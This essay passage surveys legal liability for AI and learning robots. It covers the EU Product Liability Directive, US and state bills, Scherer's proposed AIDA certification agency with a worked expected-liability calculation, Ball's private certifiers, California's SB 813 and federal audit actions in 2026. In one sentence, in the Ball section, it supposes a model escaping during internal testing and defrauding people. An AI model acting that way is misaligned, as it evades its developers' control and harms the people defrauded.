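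The European Union has dealt with learning systems more directly. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Scherer worried about almost exactly this situation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

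Foreseeability still matters under the directive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity, so the volunteers in Scherer's scikit-learn example would not be liable under it.

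The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts would sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone harmed by a business that carelessly used a sound AI product must therefore rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

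The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that US Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. A claimant who alleged careless design or inadequate warnings would have to show that the risk was foreseeable. A claimant who alleged a dangerous defect would not have to prove carelessness, but would have to prove that the defect existed when the developer sold or distributed the system and was a proximate cause of the harm.

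The timing could defeat a claim over something a robot learned a year after sale. But the bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". A developer would also escape strict liability only for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change by whoever deployed the system, and a robot's own learning is not obviously such a change. The tracking site PolicyRisk reports that the bill gained further sponsors in March 2026, but another tracker's page, *AI LEAD Act* on wtfvote.us, lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

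The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (bill A8833) would make unforeseeability a reason for liability. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in June 2025, and it went to the science and technology committee. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would be strictly liable for injuries to non-users if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have anticipated what it did. The claimant would have to show that the model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it, but would not have to prove a defect or the developer's fault.

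The bill is close to the expanded vicarious liability that Danaher had in mind, with the model in the employee's place. The developer could defend itself by showing that the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Claimants would also need to prove proximate cause, and a court might bring foreseeability back in at that step. The bill would not cover a user such as Setzer.

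The most severe proposal is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It has no legal force unless a state legislature adopts it. It would declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous, like storing explosives in a town. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that tort law already has this category, but that a statute would be quicker and more certain because courts rarely add activities to it.

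The model bill covers disasters such as a hundred deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Claimants would have to prove that a frontier model caused the harm, but not that the developer was at fault or the model was defective. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. All frontier developers that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, except those whose contribution was too remote.

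Foreseeability matters again for models with published weights, because the bill would make their developers liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. That liability would also end five years after release, although nobody can withdraw these models once they are published. For any model, the threat of damages might make the developer more careful, but victims could not sue until a catastrophe had happened, and by then the developer might be unable to pay them.

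## The proposed agency, certification and two levels of liability

Unlike these bills, Scherer's proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA, unrelated to the Canadian bill with the same initials) would reward developers for letting someone inspect their systems before sale. It would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face much heavier liability if those systems hurt anyone. Scherer offered the plan to start a conversation and said it was not a complete blueprint.

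### From application to certificate

Scherer proposes a statute that would create an agency to certify AI systems. The agency's statutory purpose would be to keep AI safe, secure, under human control and in line with human interests. The executive would appoint a board of governors, subject to the legislature's approval. The board would publish standards for achieving that purpose, covering, for example, the risk of physical injury and how people can stay in control. It would also define AI, but the legislature would have to ratify the definition because it determines how far the agency's power extends.

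The company would first test the robot under the agency's rules. Tests that complied would be exempt from strict liability, so the company could gather data without risking ruin at every trial, but it would have to test in a closed environment. Scherer suggested that the rules might exclude networked computers, systems above a certain computing power, and robots or other equipment that can move physical objects. Read literally, the last exclusion would prevent the company from testing the physical robot. It would have to run the software in a simulation, which might not include an ambulance bay. The board could allow robots in a fenced yard, but the safest test sites are usually the least like a street. A limit on computing power looks even less suitable now, since it could deny the exemption to frontier models, which arguably need testing most.

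The company would then apply for certification, handing over its complete source code, a description of the hardware and software it had used in testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency would also run its own tests. For a trained network, it would probably learn more from these tests than from the code.

The agency might certify the robot only for use on pavements, at walking pace, with an operator who can stop it remotely. If the company later wanted to use the same software in another setting, it could apply through a faster procedure. Scherer's example was a system approved for cars that a company wanted to put in aeroplanes. New versions would also get a shorter review, perhaps modelled on the one for generic drugs. That comparison understates the risk of changing software, because a generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, whereas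 retraining a network can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended.

Scherer also wanted to stop resellers from altering certified products. The company would lose its protection if it sold the robot to a shop without a licence agreement that forbade modifications.

Programs already in commercial use a year before the act passed would be presumptively exempt. If Congress passed AIDA today, this exemption would cover many powerful models, though the agency could set up a separate review for existing systems that seemed dangerous.

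### After an accident

If the certified robot blocked an ambulance and the patient died, the family would have to prove negligence in the robot's design, manufacture or operation. If they won but every company involved was insolvent, they could claim the unpaid amount from a public fund, which the agency would finance from fees or money from Congress. After any successful negligence suit over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report, as US investigators do after a plane crash.

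A careless company would therefore still have to pay. But victims of certified systems would lose the option of strict liability, which they may have under existing law. Megan Garcia, for example, could rely on strict liability for her design claims over the Character.AI app. If AIDA had been in force and the app had been certified, she would have had to prove carelessness.

If the robot has no certificate, the family does not have to prove negligence. Every company that helped develop, distribute, sell or operate the robot is jointly and severally liable. The public fund does not cover uncertified systems, so the family gets nothing if all of those companies are bankrupt.

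Scherer expected companies to argue over whether the product that caused the harm was still the certified one. A judge would settle this at a hearing before trial and, if someone had modified the product, decide when it stopped matching the certificate. If a shop had installed software to make a robot faster, for example, the shop and any later operator would face strict liability, while the maker would keep its protection.

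AIDA does not settle whether the robot's certificate remains valid when the robot changes itself. If every new route it learned voided the certificate, no learning system could stay certified for long, but if no new route did, the certificate would cover untested behaviour. The agency could perhaps certify the learning process together with fixed limits on where the robot may go. A judge would then only have to check whether those limits were still in place.

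### What a certificate is worth

Whether companies would apply depends on how much liability they would avoid. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from Scherer. Let *p* be the probability that the robot causes harm costing *H*, and let *q* be the share of such cases in which victims could prove negligence. Without a certificate, the company expects to pay *pH*. With one, it expects to pay *qpH*. It gains by certifying when the cost of certification, *C*, is less than the difference:

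*C* < (1 − *q*)*pH*

If a company's AI system has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and victims could prove negligence in 30% of cases, the company expects to pay $1 million in damages without a certificate and $300,000 with one. It would therefore spend up to $700,000 to get certified. This assumes that victims always sue, that certification does not change the risk, and that the company can pay the damages.

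The assumption that the company can pay fails for catastrophes. If there is a 0.1% chance of $1 billion in harm, the expected harm is still $1 million, but a company with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million. It expects to pay $20,000 without a certificate and $6,000 with one, so certification is worth only $14,000. That is a fiftieth of its value in the previous example, even though the possible harm is ten times larger. Any serious inspection would surely cost more than $14,000.

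Joint liability restores part of the incentive to certify. Suppose a retail chain with $480 million in assets sells the robot. Victims of an uncertified robot could then collect up to $500 million from the two companies. Certification would be worth up to $350,000 to the companies together, if victims who proved negligence could collect from the same assets. The retailer could refuse to stock the robot until its maker had a certificate. But half the harm is still more than the companies can pay, and joint liability adds little when the developer sells directly to the public or every firm in the distribution chain is small.

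Compulsory insurance, which Scherer listed among the alternatives to AIDA, might work better here. If the company had to insure against the full $1 billion, its premiums should reflect the whole risk, if insurers could price it. Scherer also mentioned treating AI systems as legal persons that own assets and can be sued. Their owners would not normally be liable for accidents unless they had given the system too little money to cover the harm it was likely to cause.

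The company's saving from certification is money that victims would otherwise have received, an expected $700,000 in the $100 million example. In exchange, the public gets an inspection, which helps only if it makes the robot safer. If the agency's tests led the company to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.2%, expected harm would fall by $800,000, and victims' expected uncompensated losses would be $140,000. If the tests changed nothing, victims would in effect be subsidising the company.

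### Danaher's objections

In his second IEET post, Danaher called the proposal clever but thought it neglected two problems that Scherer himself had described. One was finding somebody to regulate. Danaher guessed that joint and several liability was meant to encourage scattered developers to seek certification. But this assumes that they intend to make something like a consumer product, and they may not.

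He is largely right. Volunteers who publish a free model have no sales to protect and few assets to lose. AIDA would have more effect on a company that built their model into a product, since the company could be strictly liable for the whole system, but almost none on someone who downloads the model and runs it privately at home.

Danaher also objected that an agency is poorly placed to certify AI systems as safe if they act in ways nobody planned. This is less convincing for a machine with a narrow job. An inspector does not need to predict every route a robot will take to check that it cannot exceed walking pace and that its remote stop works. The objection is much stronger for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask for almost anything. A certificate limited to a few settings would exclude much of what people buy it for.

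Danaher also doubted that the agency could recruit a suitable team, because AI draws on so many fields. Scherer wanted certification staff with education or experience in AI, and with a mix of backgrounds that reflected current trends in AI research. The agency would also need enough computing power to test the largest models, a cost that Scherer did not discuss.

Danaher thought AIDA would probably be better than nothing, but he did not expect it to persuade anyone who saw AI as an existential threat. Scherer conceded much of this. If AI posed a catastrophic risk, he wrote, the law might have to follow the US system for drugs, under which a company must complete several phases of testing and obtain approval before it can sell a drug. The calculation above supports him. Strict liability would do little to deter a company that could never pay for a catastrophe, but the company would lose its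 sales if the agency withheld approval.

### Private certifiers and lighter liability

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed giving certification to private bodies. He argued that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund them. His example was the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacked funds and used outdated computer systems despite support from both parties. But he acknowledged that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable staff, so recruitment may be less of an obstacle than Danaher feared.

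Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several competing certifiers, and developers could choose to join one, which would audit them annually. In return, courts could not hold these developers liable in tort when customers misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compared AI to the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. Developers would still be liable for their own use of a model, for example if one escaped during internal testing and began defrauding people. Ball meant the plan for software, not robots.

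Ball would regulate the company rather than each model, because developers change their models almost weekly. This avoids a weakness in AIDA, under which a judge trying to establish which version of a chatbot caused an injury might have dozens to consider. But the certificate would give less information about any particular product.

Companies might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all the certifier's clients would lose their protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. The threat may be hard to carry out if most of the industry uses the same certifier.

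Ball named Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets" among his largest sources of inspiration for the plan. Like AIDA, it offers lighter liability in return for voluntary certification, but it would leave companies that stay out under existing law, where Scherer would impose liability heavier than negligence. A shorter version on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, would have shielded certified developers from all tort liability in a state, and he called it "all upside" for them.

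This also makes Ball's certificate worth less to a company than AIDA's. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of $100 million in harm, if a customer's misuse caused the harm and victims could prove ordinary negligence in 30% of cases but gross negligence in only 5%, Ball's certificate would save the company $250,000, while AIDA's would save it $700,000. Ball expected certification to bring commercial benefits too, because corporate customers would trust a certified developer more.

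Scherer also criticized negligence law because a developer that discovers a rare but terrible danger may keep quiet if the fix would be expensive, then argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. AIDA would apply negligence to certified companies, so it could create the same temptation for them. But it would also require applicants for certification to disclose all information relevant to safety. Uncertified companies would face strict liability, so that argument would be less useful to them.

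### California's SB 813

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, though Ball wrote that he had not drafted or reviewed any bill. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have licensed private certifiers. Anyone sued for injury or property damage could have defended themselves by showing that the AI system was certified at the time, unless their misconduct was intentional.

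In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described this as near-total immunity. They imagined a company that noticed serious faults in its certified self-driving cars and sent them out anyway, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer, whereas under AIDA they could sue the company for negligence. The staff also warned that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. Like Danaher, they doubted that any certification process could anticipate every risk of a system that keeps learning.

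The state's Chamber of Commerce and a group representing plaintiffs' lawyers, which often disagree about liability, both opposed the bill. The Chamber said the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. The lawyers' group argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, so companies did not need immunity.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with contrary evidence. Later amendments removed the presumption and replaced the original certifiers with "independent verification organisations", which would work under a new state commission. The Chamber still objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California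 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final bill dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing state agency, which must consult working groups of engineers and safety experts.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that on the same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The final text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as verification organisations. Companies may pay these organisations to assess them, but payment cannot depend on the result.

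No company has to hire an auditor, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The plaintiffs' lawyers had said courts could already do something close to this. SB 813 began with a larger reward than Scherer's proposal and ended with hardly any, and it never added a penalty for staying out. A company might still want an audit to reassure customers or impress a jury, but liability gives it much less reason to seek one than it would have had under AIDA.

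### Federal reviews and audits in 2026

Scherer did not give his agency the power to ban unsafe systems, because he thought it would stifle innovation. In 2026 the US government came close to using such a power without a statute like AIDA.

An executive order of 2 June directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to fall under a voluntary review, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described this as the order's most important clause. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully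 have imposed a licensing system without statutory authority anyway.

The government soon found another way to restrict models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured it to do so. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

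This gave developers a stronger reason to cooperate than AIDA would have, because losing a flagship model for weeks hurts a developer immediately, whereas a lawsuit may never come. But a developer could not find out in advance what it had to do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary because it came after release and did not rest on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Scherer's agency would have published its standards and invited public comment on its rules. The federal reviews also left liability unchanged, so they did nothing for victims.

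The administration then asked companies to arrange their own audits. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

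These auditors could examine a model before release, as Scherer's agency would have done, but the companies choose and hire them. The accord offers no relief from liability. It also sets no penalty for missing the deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Its signatories are also the developers a regulator could most easily have found.

Some lawmakers want to make audits compulsory. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which would require developers of large models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and followed its own published safety plan. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year by government-licensed organisations.

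Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He called for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties and for the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed. He based his proposal mainly on aviation regulation but also mentioned drug regulation, which Scherer had used to illustrate the stricter system that catastrophic risk might require.
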